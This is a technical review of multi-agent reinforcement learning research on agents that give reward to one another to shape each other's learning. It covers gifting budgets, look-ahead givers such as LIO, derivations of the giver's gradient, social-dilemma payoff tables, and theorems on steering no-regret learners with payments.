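# Reinforcement learners that pay one another: when giving reward becomes a way to shape another's learning

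## How one learner can pay another, and what is in question

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Usually only the environment gives rewards. A smaller line of research also lets agents reward one another, so that one agent's choices become part of another's training. An agent that uses these rewards to change what another will do later is *shaping* the other's learning.

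Reinforcement learning usually assumes that only the environment supplies reward. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traced this restriction to single-agent work, where reward has no other source. They dropped it and defined a gift as reward that one agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action.

### Policies, returns and updates

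An agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action for every observation. In most of the work on payments, a neural network computes those probabilities, and the network's adjustable numbers are the policy's *parameters*, $\theta$. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to end. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards slightly discounted. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number such as 0.99. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard aim of a learner as maximising the expected discounted return. When a game runs in episodes, each episode's return excludes rewards from later episodes.

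An *update* is the change an agent makes to its parameters after collecting experience. In policy-gradient methods the agent plays an episode, looks back at each action it took and the return that followed, and shifts its parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use this form:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

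The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen action $a_t$ more likely after the observation $o_t$. The return from step $t$ onwards, $G_t$, and the learning rate $\beta$ scale this change, and a negative return reverses it. Some experiments instead use Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it chooses at random to explore.

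When several agents learn in the same game, each agent's update changes the environment the others face. Du and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of the field. It also gives an agent a reason to shape the others' learning, since its own future reward depends on what they learn next.

Payments enter at one point. Yang and colleagues let the total reward of a recipient $j$ at each step be

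$$r^j_{\text{total}} = r^j_{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^{\,i \to j}$$

where $r^j_{\text{env}}$ is the *extrinsic reward*, the part that comes from the environment, and $r^{\,i \to j}$ is what agent $i$ sends. Nothing else in the recipient's learning rule changes. The payments become part of $G_t$, and the update treats a point from a peer exactly as it treats a point from the game. Recipients in this design cannot refuse a payment, which Yang and colleagues mention as something a more intelligent agent might do.

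### Promise and reinforcement

An offer of payment can change behaviour within an episode, without any learning, if the recipient can read the terms before it acts and its policy already responds to such terms. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) offered language-model agents a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information they shared. The group running on OpenAI's 2025 model o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks as it had without the bonus. The experiment involved no training and the environment supplied the money, so it shows agents responding to known terms rather than one learner shaping another.

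A payment that arrives after the act works by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game in which one agent can leave through a door, for a reward of +10, only if the other pulls a lever, which gives the other a reward of −1. Suppose the second agent pulls the lever while exploring, and the first sends it 2. The payment raises the second agent's total for that move from −1 to +1, so its next update makes lever-pulling more probable rather than less. The payment comes too late to influence the pull it rewards, so if the first agent goes through the door in that same episode, it would have collected its +10 without paying. The payment instead raises the chance that the second agent pulls the lever in later episodes, which Yang and colleagues expect to take many updates.

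From here on, "shaping" means only reinforcement. We can distinguish reinforcement from the promise by imagining that the recipient's parameters are frozen. If payments still change its behavior, they work through a policy that already responds to them.

The distinction is less clear in games with several rounds per episode. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that an agent in a repeated game can learn a policy that depends on whether it has received a gift. A gift in round one could then change its move in round two, with no update in between. The agent learned this response earlier, perhaps through other gifts, but this gift acts as a signal. Contracts are similarly hard to classify. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) mentions a method, MOCA, whose contracts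 restrict gifts to agents that behave in certain ways. Such a contract is a promise if the recipients know its terms beforehand, and otherwise only a rule about what to reinforce.

### Who gives

In the simplest design, Lupu and Precup added a give-reward action to each agent's list of actions and left everything else to standard reinforcement learning. Such an agent is called a *naive giver*. It learns when to give reward as it learns when to take any other action, by whether doing so is associated with a high return for itself in that episode.

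A *look-ahead giver* uses a model of how the recipient learns. It expresses the recipient's updated parameters $\hat\theta$ as a function of the payment, then calculates how its own later return would change if the payment were slightly larger or smaller. Yang and colleagues built one such agent, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others). Its payments come from an *incentive function*, a network separate from the policy, which takes the giver's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of those agents. After the recipients update, the agents play a *validation episode*, which LIO uses to measure the effect of the earlier payments. Calculating how a payment changes the giver's return requires the recipient's parameters and gradients, or an estimate of them from the recipient's observed behaviour.

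Unlike these two givers, a *planner* does not play the game itself. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) introduced an outside agent that watches the players' actions and hands out bonuses or fines to raise the sum of their extrinsic rewards. Like the look-ahead giver, this planner anticipates the players' next update, but its goal is different. The idea of anticipating an update came from LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent chooses its moves by considering how they will affect the other's next update. LOLA by itself involves no payments, and its agents shape each other's learning for their own advantage, which, as Baumann and colleagues note, does not always promote cooperation.

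### Who bears the cost

With a *zero-sum gift* the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. For $N$ players, Wang and colleagues write the resulting change in player $i$'s payoff as

$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

so that each player loses what it gives, $g_i$, and receives an equal share of what every other player gives. Summed over all players this comes to zero. Gifts move reward around but add none.

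Lupu and Precup compared this arrangement with two kinds of budget. Under a fixed budget, each agent starts every episode with an allowance that it can give away but cannot keep. A replenishable budget starts at zero and grows with the reward the agent collects from the environment. Gifts received do not count towards it, because otherwise agents could replenish one another's budgets in a loop. In both cases the giver loses no reward, and each gift adds new reward to the total. Lupu and Precup warn that if the budget is large and agents give often, the gifts could draw learning away from the game.

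LIO also pays with newly created reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* observes that the incentive function sets the amount and that nothing is deducted from the giver's own reward. Payments are instead charged to the incentive function, which learns to maximize the giver's extrinsic return in the validation episode minus $\alpha$ times the payments it made, where $\alpha$ is the *cost coefficient*. The policy that chooses the giver's moves is not charged. Yang and colleagues defend this split by arguing that only the part of the agent that produces the payments should be charged for them. That is reasonable as engineering, but it lets the designer choose the size of the charge. With a small $\alpha$, a LIO agent is charged much less for giving reward than a zero-sum giver, which loses as much as it gives.

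The planner of Baumann and colleagues also creates reward when it pays a player and destroys reward when it fines one. In most of their experiments, a cost term with a weight of 0.0002 discourages large interventions. They also tested a *revenue-neutral* planner, whose payments must sum to zero, so fines on some players fund the bonuses of others.

In Lupu and Precup's version, giving a gift also uses up the agent's turn, which it could have spent moving or collecting something. Two other set-ups let an agent give without losing a turn. Wang and colleagues attach the gift to an ordinary move, and *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) likewise makes "gift or no gift" a separate decision alongside the agent's action, under both a zero-sum and a fixed-budget rule.

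### The games

Most of the test games are *social dilemmas*, in which players have some reason to defect although all do better if all cooperate. The payoff table covers three of them. Each row lists what one player receives. The games are symmetric, so its partner's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
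|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Yang and colleagues) | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Baumann and colleagues) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | −2, −6 or −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt (Baumann and colleagues) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken (Baumann and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |

Baumann and colleagues sort these games by two motives. *Greed* is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and *fear* is what it saves by defecting against a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In either version, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. In the version with negative payoffs, a player gets 2 more if its partner cooperates instead of defecting. A payment of between 1 and 2 for each act of cooperation would therefore leave both giver and recipient better off, even if the giver funded it in full.

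**Stag Hunt** involves fear but not greed. Each of two players chooses either to hunt a stag, which is the cooperative act, or to forage alone. Both do best when they hunt together, and neither then gains by switching, but a player who hunts alone does badly. The larger the penalty for hunting alone, the surer a player must be that its partner will hunt. With the penalties used by Wang and colleagues, hunting gives more reward than foraging on average only if the partner hunts with a probability above 3/4 (at −2), 7/8 (at −6) or 11/12 (at −10). A payment in this game only has to get the learners hunting often enough for hunting to become the better choice, because after that neither is tempted to switch.

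**Chicken** is the reverse, with greed but no fear. A player earns more by defecting if the partner cooperates (3.5 instead of 3), and more by cooperating if the partner defects (2 instead of 1).

In the **Escape Room**, which Yang and colleagues write as $\mathrm{ER}(N,M)$, there are $N$ agents and a door that opens only if $M$ of them, fewer than $N$, pull a lever. Each agent can be at the start, the lever or the door. An agent receives −1 for pulling the lever or for moving anywhere while too few agents are at the lever, 0 for staying put, and +10 for getting through the open door. The episode ends when someone leaves or after five steps. The best total reward is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, of whom two must pull. Every agent earns the most by being the one at the door, so in this form each could give or receive reward. Yang and colleagues also use a one-sided version in which only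 one agent can use the door and only the other can reach the lever. This version is a cleaner test of shaping because the agent at the lever can never earn a positive extrinsic reward, so it has no reason to pull unless the other gives it reward.

In **Harvest**, agents collect apples on a map, of which they see only part. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced it as the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and an area stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking quickly, and an agent that holds back mostly leaves apples for the others. Agents also have a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either agent. For their study of gifts, Lupu and Precup gave ten agents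 a reward of 1 per apple and added a second beam, which divides a gift of 1 equally among all other agents within range. Because the agents cannot tell one another apart, a giver can reward whoever stands in front of it but cannot keep a record of who deserved it.

In **Cleanup**, agents get +1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow on one side of the map, and a river on the other side fills with waste. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and with enough waste they stop growing entirely. Each episode begins with the river that dirty. Cleaning it earns no reward, and while one agent cleans, another can pick the apples that result. Yang and colleagues sharpened the dilemma by fixing the direction agents face, so that an agent must leave the apples and go to the river to clean. They also removed the beam that lets agents knock one another out. An apple-picker can gain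 by paying a cleaner, much as the agent at the door gains by paying the one at the lever.

### What is in question

In all of these games, a well-aimed payment would sometimes serve the giver's own interest. The question is under what conditions a self-interested learner, one that maximizes only its own reward, comes to pay in order to change what another learns. Timing is the obstacle, because the giver is charged for a payment immediately but benefits only after the recipient's updates, often in an episode whose return the giver does not count when it decides to pay.

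To show that one learner pays another as a way to shape its learning, the evidence must establish three things: the payments depend on what the recipient did, they cause the recipient to behave differently after its updates, and the giver keeps paying because its own later return is higher when it does. Observing gifts is not enough. Lupu and Precup's agents begin training with entirely random actions, so they give before they have learned anything, and an agent may go on giving for a while simply because it has not yet learned to stop. A change in the recipient's behaviour is not enough either. A planner can cause one, but it pursues the players' total welfare and pays nothing out of its own reward, which leaves open what a player would do in its place.

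## Derivation: what the giver's learning signal contains

An agent that learns by gradient changes its payments only along the derivative of its objective, so it cannot learn to pay from a benefit that is missing from that derivative, however large the benefit is. Writing out the derivative for both kinds of giver states the timing problem exactly and makes it easier to see which assumptions the problem depends on.

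### The naive giver's derivative

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced LOLA, define a naive learner as one that follows the gradient of its own expected return while holding the other agents' parameters at their current values. A naive giver is such a learner with one more thing to adjust, its payments. Three premises determine what it can learn about them:

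1. The recipient's policy stays fixed during an episode and does not react to payments made in it.
2. The giver maximizes its return from that same episode.
3. A payment costs the giver something in that episode and has no other effect on the game.

Let $R^i$ be the giver's expected extrinsic return in the episode, $C$ the expected cost of its payments, and $\eta$ the parameters that set the payments. As before, $\theta^i$ and $\theta^j$ are the policy parameters of giver and recipient. Then

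$$\nabla_\eta\left[R^i(\theta^i,\theta^j) - C(\theta^i,\theta^j,\eta)\right] = -\nabla_\eta C(\theta^i,\theta^j,\eta)$$

The extrinsic return contributes nothing to the gradient because, with both policies fixed, the giver's payments cannot change what happens in the game. Later episodes contribute nothing because the giver's objective excludes them. Only the cost of the payments remains, so each gradient step lowers them until they reach zero.

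Yang and colleagues make the same argument in words to explain why they expected a give-reward action to work badly with standard reinforcement learning. Baumann and colleagues encountered a version of it with their planner. Total welfare does not depend directly on the planner's parameters, so its derivative with respect to them is zero unless the planner takes the players' updates into account. A player that gives from a budget it cannot keep loses nothing by giving, so the derivative is also zero rather than negative, and the amount it gives drifts. If giving uses up the player's turn, the derivative is negative again whenever another action would have earned the player more.

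Even in later episodes, the naive giver's learning signal omits the benefit of having taught the recipient to cooperate. A recipient that has learned to cooperate raises the giver's return in each of those episodes whether or not the giver rewards it then. The derivative compares giving reward with withholding it from the same, already improved recipient, so the improvement cancels out.

This argument applies to the expected gradient. A real learner estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes, so if a giver's return happens to be high in a few episodes where it pays, it will become more likely to pay for a while. The argument is therefore consistent with a naive giver paying in some training runs, but if a naive giver reliably kept paying, one of the premises would be false.

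### The look-ahead derivative

A look-ahead giver evaluates its return after the recipient has updated, at the new parameters $\hat\theta^j$. These depend on the payments, so the chain rule gives a term that the naive derivative lacks:

$$\nabla_\eta R^i(\hat\theta^i,\hat\theta^j) = \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} R^i(\hat\theta^i,\hat\theta^j)$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^j$ measures how much the recipient's updated parameters change when the payments change slightly. The factor $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} R^i$ measures how much a change in those parameters helps or hurts the giver. With several recipients, the giver adds up the products of these two factors, one for each recipient.

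For a recipient that learns by policy gradient, Yang and colleagues obtain the response by differentiating the recipient's update rule:

$$\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^j = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\left(\nabla_\eta G^j_t\right)^{\top}$$

The payments enter through the recipient's return $G^j_t$. The sum covers only actions the recipient took. A payment for pulling the lever has no effect on a recipient that never pulls it, so the recipient has to explore before the giver can learn anything about paying.

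The value to the giver has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it weights the recipient's actions by the giver's return. The product of the two factors is zero if the recipient does not learn from the payment or if what it learns does not affect the giver's return.

LOLA's correction term has the same structure. A LOLA agent maximizes its return after the opponent has taken one naive step, and Foerster and colleagues approximate this by multiplying the effect of the agent's own policy on the opponent's step by the value of that step to the agent. But a LOLA agent can influence its opponent only through its moves, so it must play differently to shape the opponent, which may reduce its own reward in the game. A giver with a separate payment channel can shape the other agent's learning without changing how it plays.

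The separate channel also simplifies the mathematics. Foerster and colleagues ignore the part of the derivative that captures how the value of the opponent's step itself changes with the agent's own policy. Yang and colleagues point out that this part is not generally zero in LOLA, but its counterpart in their method is exactly zero because a giver's payments do not enter its own extrinsic return. For the same reason, the naive giver's learning signal contains only the cost of giving.

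### The Prisoner's Dilemma worked through

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs that Yang and colleagues use. Let the recipient cooperate with probability $p$ and the giver with probability $q$, neither remembering earlier rounds. The giver pays $e_C$ when the recipient cooperates and $e_D$ when it defects. For each unit of increase in $p$, the recipient's expected reward per round, payments included, changes by

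$$q\left[(-1+e_C) - e_D\right] + (1-q)\left[(-3+e_C) - (-2+e_D)\right] = e_C - e_D - 1$$

The giver's own probability $q$ disappears because defecting gains the recipient exactly 1 whatever the giver does. If the recipient takes one gradient step, its new probability of cooperating is

$$\hat p = p + a\,(e_C - e_D - 1)$$

where $a$ is the effective step size, which combines the learning rate with the length of the game. Without payments, $p$ falls by $a$ at every update until the recipient always defects. A payment for cooperating that is smaller than 1 slows the fall, and one larger than 1 reverses it.

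The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 per round to the giver. Multiplying this value by the recipient's response gives a look-ahead derivative of $2a$ for $e_C$ and $-2a$ for $e_D$, so the giver should pay more for cooperation and less for defection.

Yang and colleagues use these derivatives to prove that two look-ahead givers, each paying the other, converge to mutual cooperation. The derivatives don't depend on the current policies or the current payments. What a player receives depends only on its own move, so the payments from the other player cancel out. Each update therefore raises $e_C$ by a constant amount and lowers $e_D$ by the same amount. After enough updates, $e_C - e_D$ exceeds 1, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. From then on, each player's probability of cooperating rises at every update.

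The proof assumes exact gradients and players without memory. It also lets payments take any real value, so $e_D$ can fall below zero and become a fine, although the agents in the experiments could send only amounts from 0 to 3. More importantly, the objective in the proof includes the giver's extrinsic reward and the payments it receives but subtracts nothing for the payments it makes, so nothing stops $e_C$ from growing. Yang and colleagues likewise set the cost coefficient to 0 in their experiment with this game. They therefore prove that a giver will learn to make payments when it bears no cost for them.

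### Putting the cost back

The following calculation goes beyond their paper and assumes that the giver bears the full cost of its payments, as with a zero-sum gift. The giver loses $p\,e_C + (1-p)\,e_D$ per round on average in the episode in which it pays. In the next episode, it gains 2 per round for each unit increase in the recipient's probability of cooperating. Adding the two gives the derivatives in the last column.

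| Payment | Naive giver | Look-ahead giver, cost left out | Look-ahead giver, full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| For cooperating, $e_C$ | $-p$ | $2a$ | $2a - p$ |
| For defecting, $e_D$ | $-(1-p)$ | $-2a$ | $-2a - (1-p)$ |

With $a = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, raising $e_C$ by 1 lowers the giver's reward by 0.5 per round now and raises it by 0.02 per round in the next episode. The derivative is −0.48, compared with −0.5 for a naive giver, so this look-ahead giver learns to stop giving reward almost as quickly.

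But the effect of a payment need not end after one episode. If the recipient's higher probability of cooperating persists for $n$ episodes, the giver collects $2a$ in each, and a one-off payment pays for itself when $2an > p$, that is, when

$$n > \frac{p}{2a}$$

In the example this means more than 25 episodes. The break-even point for other values is as follows.

| Recipient's probability of cooperating | $a = 0.001$ | $a = 0.01$ | $a = 0.1$ |
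|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 450 | 45 | 4.5 |

Only in the cell with 0.5 is one update far enough to look ahead.

The result depends on several assumptions. The recipient's updates must be linear, so that the change a payment makes to its probability of cooperating stays constant over later updates. The giver must make no further payments, because those would have their own costs and effects. And the recipient's probability of cooperating must not yet have reached its floor, because the benefit ends once the recipient would always defect with or without the earlier payment. In the example, an unpaid recipient starting at 0.5 reaches zero after 50 updates. The payment breaks even halfway through that period for any step size, because the time to the floor is $p/a$. Over the whole decline, a small one-off payment returns about twice what it cost,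 but a giver that looks one update ahead and bears the full cost will learn not to make it.

The assumption of linear updates is the most favourable of these. Many learners, including the players of Baumann and colleagues, adjust a parameter that a logistic function turns into a probability. Their effective step size is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, which shrinks towards zero when the recipient nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects. At $p = 0.01$ the break-even horizon is about thirteen times as long as at $p = 0.5$, even though the giver rarely has to pay. Consistent with this, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language models that begin by defecting need more prolonged incentives to cooperate before a shaping agent can exploit them.

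A designer can also make a short look-ahead sufficient by choosing a small cost coefficient $\alpha$. The derivative for $e_C$ then becomes $2a - \alpha p$, which in the example is positive for any $\alpha$ below 0.04. The values that Yang and colleagues say worked well, 0.001 and 0.0001, are far below that. They also say that if the coefficient is too large, the cost pushes the payments to zero early in training, before giver and recipient have had time to learn what the payments do. In this derivation, that is because the full cost enters the derivative from the first update, while the benefit builds up in stages and the giver counts only the first stage.

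### Recipients that react before the episode ends

The assumption that the recipient is fixed fails if its policy already responds to events during an episode. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents of this kind on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole history of the episode before each move. They played half their episodes against each other and half against simple agents with randomly drawn strategies, and had to work out from play alone whom they were facing.

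To see what such adaptation makes possible, Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the simple strategies only. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy and move to the best response within the episode. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it by reinforcement learning, without differentiating through any agent's updates. The second agent learned to extort the first by playing so that the first agent's best adaptation was to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. The agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing or removed the varied opponents, so cooperation depended on having to infer the opponent.

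These agents influenced each other through their moves, with no payments. The frozen agent's parameters never changed, so its response came from an existing policy and was not shaping in the sense used here. The derivation still applies, though. When the recipient responds within the episode, the benefit falls in the same return as the cost, and ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from it. The gifts that Wang and colleagues describe as possible signals in a repeated game would work this way.

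Actual updates can also happen within an episode. If the recipient updates after every round, the break-even condition stays the same but counts rounds instead of episodes. In the example, a payment early in a 100-round episode can then break even before the episode ends. Under policy gradient, the giver credits each payment with all the reward that follows in the episode, including reward that results from the recipient's learning, and it needs no model of the recipient to do this. In a five-round episode, the length Yang and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payment would not break even in time, even if the recipient updated after every round. Whether a giver is naive in effect therefore depends partly on the length of the episode and how often the recipient updates.

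### Givers that count later episodes

Maximizing one episode's return is only one possible objective for the giver, and research on opponent shaping has used another. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which introduced the method M-FOS, observed that most earlier methods shape only an opponent's next learning steps. M-FOS treats a series of episodes as one larger game, in which each episode is a step and its return is the reward for that step. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes how this is usually arranged. The co-player updates after every episode, while the shaping agent remembers the games played so far but updates its parameters only at the end of the series. The shaping agent's objective then includes the benefit it gets in later episodes, so it can learn to shape by trial and error. Yang and colleagues built one giver on this principle, and it updates only after a run of the recipient's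 episodes.

A one-off payment benefits the giver only if the series of episodes is long enough and the giver does not discount later episodes too steeply. With $a = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, the giver's discount factor per episode must be above about 0.96 if the effect lasts forever. If the effect ends after 50 episodes, when the unpaid recipient would have reached its floor, the factor must be above about 0.97.

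A long objective is still not enough if the learner assigns credit wrongly. Reinforcement learners usually update on a batch of episodes played in parallel. When a naive learner updates on $B$ episodes, a single action by its opponent changes the update by an amount proportional to $1/B$, but that change then affects all $B$ new episodes. The rule in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) therefore credits each action with later returns averaged over the whole batch, multiplies the current episode's return by $1/B$ to match, and sums the resulting gradients over the batch instead of averaging them.

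The payment example shows the size of the error. With a batch of 40 episodes, a payment in one episode moves the recipient's policy only a fortieth as far as it would without batching. A giver that adds up its later returns over all 40 episodes still breaks even after 25 batches, while one that counts only the episode in its own slot of the batch would need 1,000 batches. Meulemans and colleagues compared learning rules in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, where agents could make moves but not payments. Agents trained with the corrected rule shaped naive learners into cooperating early in the series and exploited them towards the end. Agents defected from the beginning if they were trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, or with a rule that ignored the batch.

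The recipient must also visibly learn during the series. When Meulemans and colleagues trained only agents with the long objective, none of which updated within a series, the group could not escape mutual defection. The agents could not observe one another learning, so their gradients contained no information about how present moves affect later policies. Adding naive learners led the learning-aware agents to cooperate with one another. For payments, this suggests that a patient giver needs an impatient recipient, or at least one that updates more often than the giver.

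The giver could also account for later episodes by extending the look-ahead derivative over more of the recipient's updates. Yang and colleagues suggest this as future work, with the giver holding its incentive function fixed and differentiating through the sequence of updates. In the linear example, each additional update would add another $2a$ to the derivative, making it positive after 25 updates. Work on shaping through moves has since revealed two difficulties.

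One danger is that the simulated recipient may drift away from the real one. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma, varying how many of the partner's updates each agent simulated. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked many steps ahead earned little because each agent was trying to extort the other. They attribute this to the simulation's assumption that the partner learns naively throughout. The simulated partner stays close to the real one over a few steps, but over many it turns into a naive learner that can be extorted, unlike the real partner. If the recipient really is naive, the longer simulation is more accurate, so the danger arises mainly when both agents are look-ahead givers.

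The other difficulty is numerical. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that gradients through long chains of updates can explode because the learning process amplifies small disturbances, and that the problem worsens when the chain also passes through an opponent's learning. Instead of differentiating through the chain, they train an update rule on the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches, with an update after each. Their method adds random noise to the agent's updates, plays four lifetimes from the same starting policies, and reinforces the changes in each lifetime that led to better later returns than in the other three. The trained rule behaves consistently with opponent shaping, although it uses only the agent's own experience. Here too the agents shape through moves, but the method shows that a learner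 can take long-delayed effects into account without a model of the other's learning rule. Training requires many simulated lifetimes.

### Selection between training runs

Even if every learner maximizes only its immediate reward, an outside process may select which learners survive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how such selection can produce behaviour that the learner's own objective gives it no reason to learn. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not learn the behaviour at above-chance rates even with ample capacity and training. In these terms, the incentive to give reward is present in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hidden from a naive giver.

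The test is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next. The agent's discount factor is 0, so its objective includes the loss but not the larger gain. This is a simplified version of the naive giver's problem. Agents trained by policy gradient alone almost always learned to defect, as the derivation predicts.

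Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward function stayed the same, yet agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperators were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, so they had higher rewards when the algorithm compared learners, and it copied them. Population-based training could likewise lead naive givers to pay, if each giver kept the same recipient and the comparison came after the recipients had learned. The gradient would still push payments down within each run, so the outcome would depend on whether selection or the gradient was stronger.

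Selection produced cooperation even when it took place after every step, which a longer horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago too, and is therefore likely to be collecting the reward for it. To isolate this mechanism, they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards that have followed it. Since the agent mostly repeats its last action, most of the rewards in each average also reflect having taken the same action one step earlier, so the effects of the previous action are attributed to the present one.

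A naive giver that learns by Q-learning can wrongly estimate that paying is profitable within a single episode if it pools data from periods when it had been paying for some time with data from periods when it had long since stopped. The recipient has learned to cooperate in the first case but not in the second. The exact derivative excludes this error, but an algorithm that only approximates the derivative may make it. A giver that keeps paying because of this error does so because payments raised its later return, though its estimate of a payment's effect in the current episode is wrong.

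Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's action goes to whichever learner comes next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. It could also serve as a control in experiments with gifts. If givers stop giving once their recipients rotate between episodes, the return from their own earlier gifts was probably what sustained the giving. If they continue, something else sustains it, such as a recipient that responds within the episode.

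## Theorems: payments to learners and to rational players

The derivatives above describe recipients with particular update rules. Game theorists have proved results about payments to much wider classes of recipient, but these results usually assume a payer with more power than a learner inside the game. The payer may know everyone's payoffs, be able to commit to an offer, or have no reward of its own to protect.

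### Steering no-regret learners

A learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is the total reward the best single strategy would have earned against the moves the others actually made, minus the total the learner collected. A *no-regret* learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, often in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard algorithms guarantee this, but neural networks trained by policy gradient, which receive the payments in many of the experiments, generally have no such guarantee.

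Players can have no regret and still end up with a poor outcome. Two players who forage forever in the Stag Hunt have no regret, because hunting alone would have earned each of them less. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, asked whether a mediator outside the game could use payments to move such learners to a better equilibrium. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. The mediator knows the game and an upper bound on the learners' regret. Before each round, it sets how much it will pay each player for each possible outcome, and it cannot fine them. It succeeds if play converges to the target equilibrium while the average payment per round tends to zero. Without the second condition, the problem would be trivial, because the mediator could keep paying players enough to make them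 behave however it wanted.

In games where each player makes one choice per round, the mediator can steer learners to any equilibrium that involves no randomizing. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it pays player $i$

$$p_i = \begin{cases} b & \text{if everyone plays the target action} \\ 1+b & \text{if } i \text{ plays it and someone else does not} \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play it} \end{cases}$$

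The 1 compensates a player for the others' deviations, and the small bonus $b$ makes the target action better by at least $b$ whatever the others do. Every deviation then adds at least $b$ to the player's regret, so a player with total regret $R(T)$ can deviate at most $R(T)/b$ times. The mediator pays the bonus in nearly every round but the compensation only when someone deviates. For $n$ players its average payment is therefore at most about

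$$b + \frac{n\,R(T)}{b\,T}$$

A large bonus increases the payments, but a small one lets the learners deviate for longer. When regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the bonus that best balances the two makes both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$. For two players whose regret is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the theorem guarantees an average payment below 0.18 after a million rounds, and halving that bound takes sixteen times as many rounds.

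The Stag Hunt of Baumann and colleagues needs less compensation than the general formula allows. Suppose the mediator pays a player $1+b$ for hunting alone and $b$ for hunting together. A player then gets $1+b$ for hunting and 1 for foraging if the partner forages, or $3+b$ for hunting and 2 for foraging if the partner hunts. Once both have learned to hunt, the mediator pays only $b$ to each player.

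The average payment can shrink to zero, but no fixed total budget is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that has a good equilibrium and a bad one. After an initial period, the learners in their proof play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments. Otherwise, they choose moves that earn more than 1/2 in payments. A mediator with budget $B$ can therefore disrupt the bad equilibrium at most $2B$ times, after which the learners play it forever. Their regret stays below $2\sqrt{T}$, so they are still no-regret learners.

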